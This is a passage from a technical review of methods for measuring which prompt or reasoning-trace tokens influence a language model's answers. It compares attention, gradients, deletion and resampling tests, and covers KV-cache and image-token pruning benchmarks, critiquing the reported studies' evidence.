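Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers, to find which parts of the trace influenced the final response. They used reading questions that require some reasoning and survey questions about world affairs. AT2 again outperformed average attention and gradients on both measures, and performed about as well as running many deletions for each response.

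The displays for the survey questions show that average attention can also be too broad. For a response about Israel and democracy in the Middle East, the paper displayed every sentence of the trace that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Average attention marked eight sentences, AT2 marked five, and the method based on 256 deletions marked two. Two may not be the right number, because the deletion method uses a technique that pushes small scores to zero. But a display that marks most of a trace doesn't help a reader much to find what mattered.

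AT2 has also been used to prune prompts. In HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia, each answer requires information from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The model first answered with all the passages in the prompt. AT2 then scored each passage's importance to that answer, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring passages. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by the results of 32 deletions per question.

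This pruning differs from that in SpAtten or H2O because the model starts again from a shorter prompt, so the new answer can't use any information from the deleted passages. The better answers show that passages with high scores tended to be relevant, but this is only indirect evidence that the scores are faithful. If a misleading passage caused a wrong first answer, a faithful score would rank that passage high, and keeping it would preserve the mistake.

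### Information the model has more than once

Deleting sentences one at a time can give both mentions of a repeated date a score of zero. Random deletions partly solve this problem. Suppose a model gives the right date with probability 0.9 if the prompt mentions it at least once, and 0.1 if not. If each mention is deleted with probability one half, both disappear a quarter of the time. When the first mention is present, the probability of the right date is always 0.9. When it is absent, the average is 0.5, because the second mention is there half the time. A linear model fitted to these results therefore gives each mention a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With *m* mentions, the score of each is

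$$\frac{0.8}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

For ten mentions this is only 0.0016, so a fact that the prompt repeats throughout will still look unimportant. (ContextCite uses log-odds and pushes small scores to zero, so its exact numbers would differ.)

How often repetition causes this problem depends on the text. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) deleted whole paragraphs from HotpotQA prompts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared the effect of each deletion with the summed effects of deleting the paragraph's sentences one at a time. The correlation was 0.97, so repetition within a paragraph rarely caused the problem in these prompts. Repetition across documents may be more common, for instance when a search returns five articles about the same event, but this comparison doesn't cover it.

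Information in a prompt can also be redundant because the model learned it in training. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting the sentence will hardly change the answer to a question about the capital. But the model may have copied "Paris" from the prompt when the sentence was there, so the deletion shows that the model didn't need the sentence, not that it didn't use it.

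Liu and colleagues also found that deletions have very similar effects in different models. They took responses generated by the 70-billion-parameter model and measured how deleting each sentence changed the probability of those responses in smaller Llama models. The effects in the large model had a correlation of 0.94 with those in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those in a 1-billion-parameter model. AttriBoT, which uses small models as one of its shortcuts, predicted the large model's deletion effects better than the large model's own attention, summed over all heads and layers.

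That counts against the summed score, but it also casts doubt on the test. If a model a seventieth of the size gives nearly the same results, the outcome must depend largely on which sentence contains the answer. A score can therefore do well on question answering by identifying that sentence, even if it reflects nothing specific to the model it is supposed to explain.

### Comparing with random tokens

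A prediction may also change simply because deletion damages the text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) controls for this by comparing each explanation with random sets of the same number of tokens, whose deletion should damage the text about as much.

Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

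where *s* is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens. If the explanation retains more than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would win about half the time.

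Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all layers and heads to get an equal-weight score, which they compared with gradients. In a second method of removal, they replaced tokens with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the answer. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the seven models.

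| Task | Attention, other tokens deleted | Gradients, other tokens deleted | Attention, other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 57.2 | 47.1 | 53.1 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 68.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.5 | 59.4 | 65.8 |
| Topic of news articles | 56.4 | 48.5 | 54.3 |

With deletion, attention beat gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Attention fell below 50% in only four combinations, while gradients did so in 14. Attention did much better here than the LSTM studies of 2019 would suggest. Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for classifying news topics, but in their deletion results attention did better on that task in six of the seven models.

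Gradients were easy to beat, though, because they often did worse than randomly chosen tokens. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", they selected the word "a". On single-sentence sentiment and news topics, attention was only slightly better than chance. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. On full film reviews, attention won 94.9% of comparisons for Qwen 2.5 and 44.0% for GPT-2. In French, it won 80.8% for Llama 3.1 and 15.8% for GPT-2, where it did far worse than choosing tokens at random.

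Deleting tokens and replacing them can give opposite results. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4% of comparisons with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. Gradients won about 83% with either method. On full film reviews, the same model's attention score won 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while replacement preserves its length.

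They recommend reporting both results and trusting them more when they agree, as they did for Qwen 2.5 on the sentence-pair task (77.3% and 77.5%). This is sensible, but two methods can agree because they share an error. The replacement text may also contain evidence for a different answer. Attention-based scores might then do worse because the new text outweighed the tokens they selected, even if the model had relied on those tokens in the original.

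In a small test on GPT-2, the results depended on how tokens were removed, even with random baselines. When tokens were deleted, attention beat the random sets in 59.8% of comparisons on single-sentence sentiment, and gradients did so in 52.8%. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder for unknown words lowered these figures to 12.9% and 22.0%, which put gradients ahead. The random sets had the same placeholders, so damage to the text should have affected both sides of each comparison. Basu and Chakraborty left placeholders out of their main experiments because the placeholders produced degenerate outputs.

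Attention's win rate for GPT-2 also varied with the wording of the instruction, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the same sentiment question. GPT-2 is a difficult case because its accuracy with the standard wording was only 52%, about what guessing would achieve. If it barely responds to a sentence's content, it may not rely on any particular words.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty also checked, for three models, whether explanations that matched the words people had marked as evidence had higher win rates against random tokens. The correlations were all below 0.04, so in this task, an explanation's agreement with people's choices did not help predict its win rate.

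### Controlling how much text remains

Soft erasure is another way to deal with the unnatural text that deletion produces. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than keeping a fixed share of tokens. It sets the input vectors of the other tokens to zero. Repeating this many times tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

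Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in the existing version of this test. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the model's prediction is more likely to stay the same. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores then got 0.132 on the sufficiency measure, where higher is better, beating both attention (0.052) and the best established gradient method (0.089).

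Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same number of tokens on average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep an average of 1.1 tokens out of three. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep an average of 1.6 without changing the tokens' ranking. They repeat the test with targets from 5% to 95% of the text and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

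With this correction, attention did well on the largest model Huang and Chan tested, which has 70 billion parameters. Averaged over five datasets, it had the highest sufficiency score, at 0.619, compared with 0.590 to 0.603 for gradient methods and 0.510 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.416, higher than those of the standard gradient methods (0.366 to 0.385) and random scores (0.377). Only Grad-ELLM, their own combination of attention and gradients, scored higher, at 0.420.

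These figures are for attention in the last layer only, so they don't directly support summing attention over all layers. They also only partly carry over to the two smaller models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. On those models, attention still beat random scores on sufficiency, but the two were nearly level on comprehensiveness (0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other).

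Most methods, including those based on gradients, outperformed random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models needed more context to do the task or the methods had ranked the top tokens wrongly. Either possibility makes it harder to explain an answer by highlighting a few words.

Huang and Chan also erased tokens while keeping the model's original attention weights. Normally, erasing a token changes where the model attends, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of losing that token's content. With the weights fixed, several methods did slightly better than attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the best gradient method scored 0.584 on sufficiency and attention scored 0.569. From these small differences, Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive attention without having much effect on the output. This is consistent with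 the deletion formula for a single head, where the effect depends on the value vector as well as the weight.

Finally, they ran an ordinary deletion test. They removed tokens from the top of each ranking in steps of 5% and recorded how often the model's prediction changed. Higher scores mean predictions changed after fewer deletions.

| Model and task | Attention | Best of four gradient methods | Random |
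|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full film reviews | 0.257 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| Llama, single-sentence sentiment | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| Llama, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, full film reviews | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, single-sentence sentiment | 0.355 | 0.301 | 0.290 |
| Mistral, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.234 |

Attention did clearly better than gradients on sentiment, where a few words such as "boring" can determine the answer. On questions about a passage, gradients did better in both models, and for Llama attention was hardly better than a random ranking. To answer such a question, the model has to match it with the relevant part of the passage, and it may do this in earlier layers than the one Huang and Chan took their attention weights from.

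## Experiments on the model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. Using attention to find the steps that mattered would take little compute, and AT2's weighted version of attention picked out influential parts of a small model's traces. To check an attention-based ranking of steps, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without a given step. They can test this in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same sentence.

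### What happens without a step

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two of these methods on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences each.

One test interrupts the model after each sentence of its reasoning and forces it to answer at once. A sentence counts as important if the answers given after it differ from those given before it. Sentences with calculations scored highest on this test.

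The other test, resampling, goes back to the point just before a sentence, lets the model write something else there and continue to a new answer, and repeats this 100 times. Bogdan and colleagues drop the replacements that mean roughly the same as the original sentence *S*. They compare the remaining answers with those from 100 continuations that keep *S*:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

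The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. On this test, plans and expressions of doubt ("Wait...") scored higher than calculations and recalled facts.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplies the five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading digit needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Under resampling, the chance of a correct answer jumps at sentence 13. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show the jump, because the model hasn't started the conversion yet. The later multiplications tend to look unimportant under resampling, because once the model has the plan, it does much the same arithmetic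 in every continuation.

*EpiKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) uses a third test, which changes a trace after the model has finished it. The test overwrites 32 tokens at a time with filler, leaves the rest of the trace in place and has the model write its answer again. If the answer changes, the overwritten tokens count as important. In a trace about how many divisors 196 has, overwriting changed the answer for only 3 of the 62 windows, one containing the plan and two containing the conclusion. Overwriting the prime factorization made no difference, presumably because the conclusion still contained the correct answer, 9.

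The factorization may still have helped produce the 9. Overwriting it leaves its result in the later text, and resampling gives the model a chance to redo the work, so a necessary calculation can score close to zero on both tests. The answer may depend on a single sentence that states the result, even if the model worked the result out much earlier. The written factorization is also an incomplete record of the work, because the model carried out each multiplication inside its layers and may have had a likely answer before it wrote anything.

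### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, rank single tokens instead of sentences. Their method, greedy pruning, starts from a question *Q*, a correct trace and its answer *A*, and repeats three steps:

1. Delete each remaining token of the trace in turn, and compute how probable the model finds the rest of the trace together with the answer.
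2. Permanently remove the token whose deletion leaves this probability highest.
3. Start again with the shorter trace.

The method aims to preserve $\log P(R, A \mid Q)$, where *R* is the tokens that remain. It ranks tokens by the order in which it removes them, and those that last longest count as most important. The method is slow. Removing 30% of the tokens from 8,000 traces of about 250 tokens each took about 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

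Recomputing the effects after every removal takes a lot of compute, but it matters because deleting one mention of a repeated result makes the other more important. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that a ranking from the full trace predicted later removals less well than a ranking updated along the way, especially once much of the text was gone. Tokens in these traces therefore had no fixed order of importance, which is a problem for any heat map that gives each token one score.

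They also sorted the tokens of 1,000 solutions to grade-school word problems into six categories. Numbers, operators and equations were kept far longer than average. Pronouns were removed first, and verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "twice" and "total", were also removed early.

Part of this pattern may come from the scoring rule rather than from the model's reliance on the equations. The probability that pruning tries to preserve includes the probability of every remaining token, so deleting an unlikely token raises it even if that token affected nothing else. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 (log probabilities of −0.11 and −2.30) and neither influences the rest of the text. Greedy pruning will delete the unlikely token, because that leaves a total of −0.11 instead of −2.30.

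Mathematical symbols are often easy to predict in a worked solution. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür tried a baseline that removes the most predictable tokens first, symbols were among those removed early. When they changed greedy pruning to preserve only the probability of the answer, symbols still lasted longer than the other categories, but by a smaller margin. Predictability therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the symbols' survival.

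Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared greedy pruning with H2O indirectly. They shortened the same traces by several methods, trained a weaker model (Llama-2-7B) on the results of each, and measured how well it solved new problems. For H2O, they deleted the tokens with the lowest summed attention. The model did better when trained on greedily pruned traces than on H2O's at every length they tried. Greedy pruning also beat a method that learned which tokens matter from labels based on GPT-4.

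This is reasonable evidence against using summed attention to shorten text, with two reservations. First, H2O introduced its score for cache eviction, which can leave a token's information at other positions. Second, a student's accuracy depends on which text is good to learn from, and that may differ from the text that determined the teacher's answer.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe their ranks as a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to deletion, and say they are "not intended as faithful or causal explanations of a model's internal computation".

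### Predicting deletion effects from attention

The same paper contains the strongest result in favour of attention. For each token, Singh and Hakkani-Tür recorded the average attention it received from later tokens in every head of Llama-3.1-8B, giving 1,024 numbers per token. They trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers how probable the text would be after deleting the token. With 200 training problems, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 new problems.

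Like AT2, this network learned how to read each head, so its success doesn't rehabilitate the equal-weight sum.

Token position may also explain part of the correlation. Even when attention is spread evenly, early tokens receive more of it on average than late ones, so a network could infer a token's position from these numbers. Position probably also affects the outcome of a deletion, because removing an early token changes the context of more of the trace than removing a late one. Training the same network on position alone and comparing its result with 0.88 would test this, but the paper reports no such baseline.

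Trace length could raise the correlation further, depending on how Singh and Hakkani-Tür calculated it. Suppose a short trace has a total log probability of about −30 and a long one about −90, and deleting any single token shifts either total by only a few points. A network that had learned to detect only trace length would then predict the totals well across a mixed set, but couldn't rank the tokens within any one trace. This wouldn't be a problem if they calculated the correlation separately for each trace and then averaged the results, but they don't say whether they did.

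### Testing attention against changed answers

Kolawole and Smith compared several signals with the results of their overwriting test, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. One was summed attention, the signal behind H2O. Another was the size of the change in the hidden state from one token to the next, at a given layer:

$$g_\ell(t) = \lVert h_\ell(t) - h_\ell(t-1) \rVert$$

They expected large changes at turning points in the reasoning, such as the end of a step. The table shows each signal's rank correlation with importance on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Every signal except summed attention is an average over 64 tokens.

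| Signal | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | 0.050 | −0.011 |
| Evenness of attention (entropy) | 0.176 | −0.139 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 10 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Hidden-state change, layer 21 | −0.109 | −0.227 |
| Variance within key vectors | 0.214 | −0.022 |
| *Standard error of each correlation* | *0.113* | *0.354* |

Kolawole and Smith conclude that hidden-state change tracks importance more closely than summed attention does, with a large change at layer 10 marking important tokens and a large change at layer 21 marking dispensable ones. The correlations support this, but the standard errors are too large to settle it. On MATH-500, the gap between summed attention and layer 10 is 0.091, which is less than one standard error. Both signals come from the same traces, so the gap may be more certain than this suggests, but the paper doesn't test it. Kolawole and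 Smith also chose the layers by their correlations on MATH-500, which favours hidden-state change in this comparison. Given the standard error, summed attention's correlation of 0.050 is compatible with anything from about −0.17 to 0.27, so it could be useless or modestly informative.

Two of the correlations also changed sign with the task. The correlation for the evenness of attention fell from 0.176 on competition problems to −0.313 on grade-school problems, and the one for key variance fell from 0.214 to −0.261. The standard error on the grade-school problems was 0.053. High values of either measure thus tended to fall on unimportant text in the grade-school problems, though these problems have much shorter traces as well as being easier. Singh and Hakkani-Tür obtained their 0.88 on the same grade-school collection, so it may not carry over to harder problems.

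The choice of filler also affected the results. Kolawole and Smith first overwrote text with the token that marks the end of a document, which changed the answer for 17.6% of windows. Fillers that carry no signal to stop changed it for about 11.5%, so roughly a third of the original changes came from the filler rather than the missing text. With random tokens as filler, the average correlation across the layers around layer 10 fell from 0.077 to 0.019.

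Kolawole and Smith also warn that hidden-state change drifts with position over a long trace, regardless of the tokens' content. It falls at layer 10 and rises at layer 21. A correlation pooled over whole traces therefore overstates how well the signal ranks tokens within a trace. For example, if 10% of the tokens in the first half of a trace are important and 40% in the second half, any quantity that rises steadily with position will correlate with importance, even if it doesn't distinguish important tokens from their neighbours. Kolawole and Smith remove the drift from their eviction score by comparing each change with the previous 64 tokens. The correlations in the table use the uncorrected signal, so the warning seems to apply to them too.

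Bogdan and colleagues used only the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. They scored each sentence by the attention it received through these heads from sentences at least four further on. They compared these scores with resampling, this time measuring how much a sentence changed what the model wrote later. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

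The correlation of 0.22 is less poor than it sounds, because the interventions hardly agree with each other either. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. Those effects had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effects from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences close together, so no score could match both closely. Blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling includes everything that follows from a different sentence, and 100 samples leave some noise.

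Bogdan and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each trace, so differences between traces can't have produced it, but position within a trace could have. They found no sign that position invalidated their results, though their only correction for it was to ignore the nearest sentences.

The two measures also disagree about self-checks ("Let me verify..."). Receiver heads attend strongly to these sentences, as they do to plans and expressions of doubt. Resampling confirms that plans and doubts matter, but self-checks had relatively little effect on the final answer, even though a heat map from these heads would highlight many of them.

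Switching off receiver heads lowered accuracy more than switching off other heads, but only when many were switched off. Accuracy was 64.1% with all heads on. It fell to 27.7% without the 512 heads whose attention was most concentrated, over a quarter of the total, and to 37.3% without 512 others from the same layers. Receiver heads contribute to the model's reasoning, but these results don't show that the sentences they attend to are the ones that decided an answer.

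Other researchers already treat the score as a measure of influence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses it to choose which sentences of a trace to alter, so that a competitor's model learns less from copying the trace. That may work well enough on average over many traces, but with a correlation of 0.22, it would be risky to claim that a particular sentence drove a particular answer.

### Attention from the end of the trace

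A summed score includes attention from every later token, most of which played no part in determining the answer. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses only attention from the marker that ends a reasoning model's trace. In finished traces, this marker attended mostly to passages that started the reasoning or stated key conclusions.

To get the same signal while the model is still reasoning, they interrupt it about every 200 tokens with a prompt that says time is up and asks for a one-sentence summary, followed by the end marker. They record how much attention the marker gives to each earlier token of the trace. They divide the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", average the scores within each step, and evict tokens from the cache, starting with the lowest-scoring steps. Then they remove the prompt and let the model continue.

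A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from solving ten more problems on three small tests, seven on the two 30-problem AIME tests and three on the 40-problem AMC test. On the AIME tests, Choi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing what to evict.

| Tokens to evict | Solved, AIME 2024 | Solved, AIME 2025 |
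|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 7 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 10 |
| Lowest summed attention (H2O) | 12 | 8 |
| Lowest attention from the end marker | 14 | 11 |

The end marker did best on both tests, but random eviction improved the AIME 2025 score by three quarters as much. Each result comes from one run with random sampling, so a difference of two or three problems could easily be luck.

If the improvement is real, it is evidence against treating low attention as lack of influence. Evicting the low-scoring steps changed which problems the model solved, so those steps must have affected its answers, mostly for the worse. To understand why the original model got a problem wrong, a researcher would need to see the steps that this method discards.

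Kolawole and Smith found that evicting tokens can also change whether a model answers at all. They tested a version of their method that scores each token once, when the model writes it. With the cache limited to 1,024 tokens, the model made 182 errors on 495 competition problems, compared with 149 without eviction. In both cases, 60 of the errors were wrong answers. The others were runs that hit the length limit without an answer, usually because the model had started to repeat itself. In one such run, the model found the correct answer, 2220, and then wrote "which is 2220" 279 times.

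The full method instead ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last eight tokens at one layer, and uses that ranking to fill the cache. It made 147 errors. Recent attention was therefore useful here, and it shows what the model is using at the moment. A total over the whole trace hides the fact that a token can be essential while the model checks a result and useless a hundred tokens later.

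### Credit that belongs to the prompt

When a model reasons in writing, attention from the answer misleads people who want to know which part of their question led to that answer. Suppose the question says that Ana has three boxes of four pens and gives away two pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", then "The answer is 10". It can copy the 10 from the second step, so the written reasoning receives most of the attention and the sentence about the boxes receives hardly any. Deletion has the same weakness, because removing the boxes from the question barely changes the probability of "The answer is 10" if the written reasoning stays in place.

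Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit back. Their method, CAGE, works with any score for how much one piece of text influenced another, such as attention, gradients or the effects of deletion. It scores the influence of all earlier text on every sentence the model wrote, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. For the example, the results might be:

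| Sentence the model wrote | Credit to "three boxes of four" | Credit to "gives away two" | Credit to "3 × 4 = 12" | Credit to "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.90 | 0.10 | | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| "The answer is 10" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Only a tenth of the answer's credit goes directly to the question, split evenly between the two facts. CAGE passes the credit of each written sentence back to the text that sentence came from. For "12 − 2 = 10", the boxes get 0.10 directly and 0.60 × 0.90 through the multiplication, for a total of 0.64. The boxes' share of the answer's credit is therefore 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.65. The remaining 0.35 goes to the pens Ana gave away.

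With *A* for the table of direct credit and *I* for the identity matrix, the total over all such routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Attention rollout uses the same idea, but it follows information through the model's layers, while CAGE follows it through the text the model has written.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems padded with sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly the credit they would get under an even split, so higher is better. They also replaced the question's sentences in order of credit and measured how quickly the original output became improbable, where a lower score is better. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with two starting scores: the effect of replacing each sentence, and attention summed over all heads and layers and multiplied by integrated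 gradients.

| Starting score | Coverage, direct credit | Coverage, CAGE | Replacement test, direct credit | Replacement test, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing a sentence | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.409 |

CAGE improved performance on every replacement test in the paper's main results, across several models, datasets and starting scores. It helped the attention-based score much less than the replacement-based score, and the attention-based score with CAGE still did worse on these tests than the replacement-based score without it. CAGE passes direct credit along the graph, so any errors in that credit spread too.

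Setting negative scores to zero means that CAGE can't show when a sentence counted against an answer. Walker and Ewetz made this choice because negative credit became unstable as it passed through the graph. The scaling also makes each row add up to 1, so all the credit must eventually reach the question, and none is left for what the model learned in training. When the model in the hexadecimal example wrote that 16⁴ is 65,536, the number may have come from its training, but CAGE would still trace it to the wording of the question.

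Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction "rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation". It can show that "3 × 4 = 12" came from the sentence about the boxes, but not how the model got 12.

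## What pruning benchmarks show about the scores

Designers of pruning methods usually judge a score by comparing a model's benchmark results with and without the lowest-scoring tokens. Attention scores can do very well by this measure. Wang and colleagues reported that SpAtten reduced the number of tokens processed by a factor of about 1.9 on average across all their benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy. On eight GPT-2 benchmarks, token pruning cut the data fetched from memory by a factor of 3.8. These results alone don't establish that the remaining tokens are the ones the model used.

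### What preserved accuracy leaves open

If a model gives the same answer after pruning, the remaining tokens were enough to produce it, but the full model may have relied on others. Suppose a tenancy agreement states the rent in a clause and again in a table at the end, and the full model takes the figure from the clause. If a pruning method removes the clause, the model takes the same figure from the table and its answer doesn't change. Anyone who treats the surviving tokens as the explanation will then attribute the full model's answer to the table, which it didn't use.

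A mediocre ranking could also have produced SpAtten's figures. A 1.9-fold reduction keeps a little over half of the tokens, so an important token only has to rank in the top half to be kept. The results with pruned text also come from a retrained model rather than the original.

Pruning can raise a model's benchmark scores. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) tested several eviction methods on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.27 over 16 tasks with its full cache. With half the cache evicted, it averaged 48.92 under Kim and Park's method and 48.46 under Expected Attention, the importance score of Devoto and colleagues. As with the gains on reasoning traces, the higher averages mean that the evicted tokens had influenced some of the full model's answers, even though the benchmark results make them look dispensable.

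Methods that keep very different tokens can also perform equally well. Kim and Park had a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters attempt the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It solved nine with a full cache. When they limited the cache to a quarter of the maximum length of a trace, it again solved nine under five of the seven eviction methods. One of the five, KeyDiff, ignores attention and keeps the tokens whose keys differ most from the others. If the tokens that survived eviction explained an answer, these methods would give competing explanations that the results supported equally well. The equal totals also don't show whether the model solved the same nine problems each time.

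An average can hide changes in individual results. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly both before and after pruning may have gone from right to wrong on as many as ten questions and from wrong to right on the same number. A user therefore learns very little from the total about why the model gave a particular answer.

How much pruning appears to hurt a model also depends on the measure. In *DepthKV*, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) used summed attention to decide which 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's cache to evict on HotpotQA. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 72% to 47%, but a language model acting as judge gave the pruned model a higher average mark for correctness than the unpruned one, 3.59 out of 5 compared with 3.39.

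### Random and reversed choices

A pruning benchmark is more informative about a score if researchers also test the model with the same number of tokens chosen at random, and with the same number the score ranks lowest. If the ranking is useful, the model should perform best with the highest-ranked tokens, worse with random ones, and worst with the lowest-ranked ones.

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* using LLaVA-1.5-7B, which turns a picture into 576 image tokens that a language model reads together with a question. They tested FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the last token of the prompt, whereas SpAtten sums attention over all positions. FastV then removes the lowest-ranked tokens after the second layer. The table shows how much of the full model's performance each choice retained,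 averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Image tokens kept | 144 of 576 | 64 of 576 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Highest attention within each part of the image | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Highest attention overall (FastV) | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Lowest attention overall | 70.8% | 61.8% |

With 144 tokens, the highest-ranked tokens retained 19 percentage points more than the lowest-ranked ones, so the attention score clearly contains information. It still did worse than chance. A random choice covers the whole picture, while FastV favoured the bottom. In 8,910 examples, the tokens near the end of the image sequence received much more attention than the others and survived far more often. (Summed scores on text favour early tokens instead.)

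To test this explanation, Wen, Gao and colleagues divided the image into windows and kept the most attended tokens in each one. This closed about two thirds of the gap between attention-based selection and random choice when they kept 144 tokens, and about four fifths when they kept 64, but it never outperformed random choice. Once the selection covered the image evenly, ranking tokens by attention within each window brought no measurable benefit on average.

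The size of the gap may depend on the implementation. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, ran FastV on the same model with only 128 tokens. On the same eight benchmarks, their results average about 96% of the full model's performance, well above the 89.8% that Wen, Gao and colleagues found with more tokens. The two studies differ most on the Chinese version of a multiple-choice test, where FastV scored 42.1 in one and 56.6 in the other. Zhao and colleagues didn't test choosing tokens at random, which might also have done better in their setup.

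The two studies agree closely on some tasks. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, FastV scored 71.8 and 72.0, while choosing tokens at random scored 79.4. On GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate, FastV scored 56.5 and 55.8, while random choice scored 59.0. The evidence that FastV does worse than random choice is therefore solid for these tasks but weaker for the overall average.

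Zhao and colleagues also showed that attention becomes much more useful after two corrections. Using many images, they estimated how attention rises with position, then divided each token's attention by the value expected at its position. They set the scores of padding, the blank areas around a picture, to zero because padding acts as an attention sink. FastV's average over ten benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1, and its POPE score rose from 72.0 to 83.1. The corrections improved the averages of all six attention-based methods the researchers tried. A heat map of the uncorrected scores would have highlighted the bottom of the picture and some of the padding.

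Attention from the question helps most when the question determines which part of the image matters. In the study by Wen, Gao and colleagues, FastV scored 53.6 on questions about writing in a picture, compared with 51.7 for choosing tokens at random. SparseVLM, which is also guided by the question, scored 54.9.

They also used Visual Haystack, in which the model has to find the right picture among several and say whether it contains a certain object. With three pictures and 77.8% of the image tokens removed, FastV scored 58.3 and random choice 55.6. When they ranked tokens by attention from the last image token instead of the last text token, the score was 55.8, about the same as random choice. FastV's small advantage here thus seems to come from the text. But with two pictures, random choice was slightly ahead, 62.1 to 61.2, and all these scores had a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

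Some benchmarks barely test how well the scores rank tokens. On VizWiz, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the model scored 50.0 with all image tokens, 48.4 with only the 144 least attended ones, and 51.9 with a random 144. Good performance on VizWiz after pruning is therefore almost no evidence that the method kept the right tokens.

### Random eviction on text

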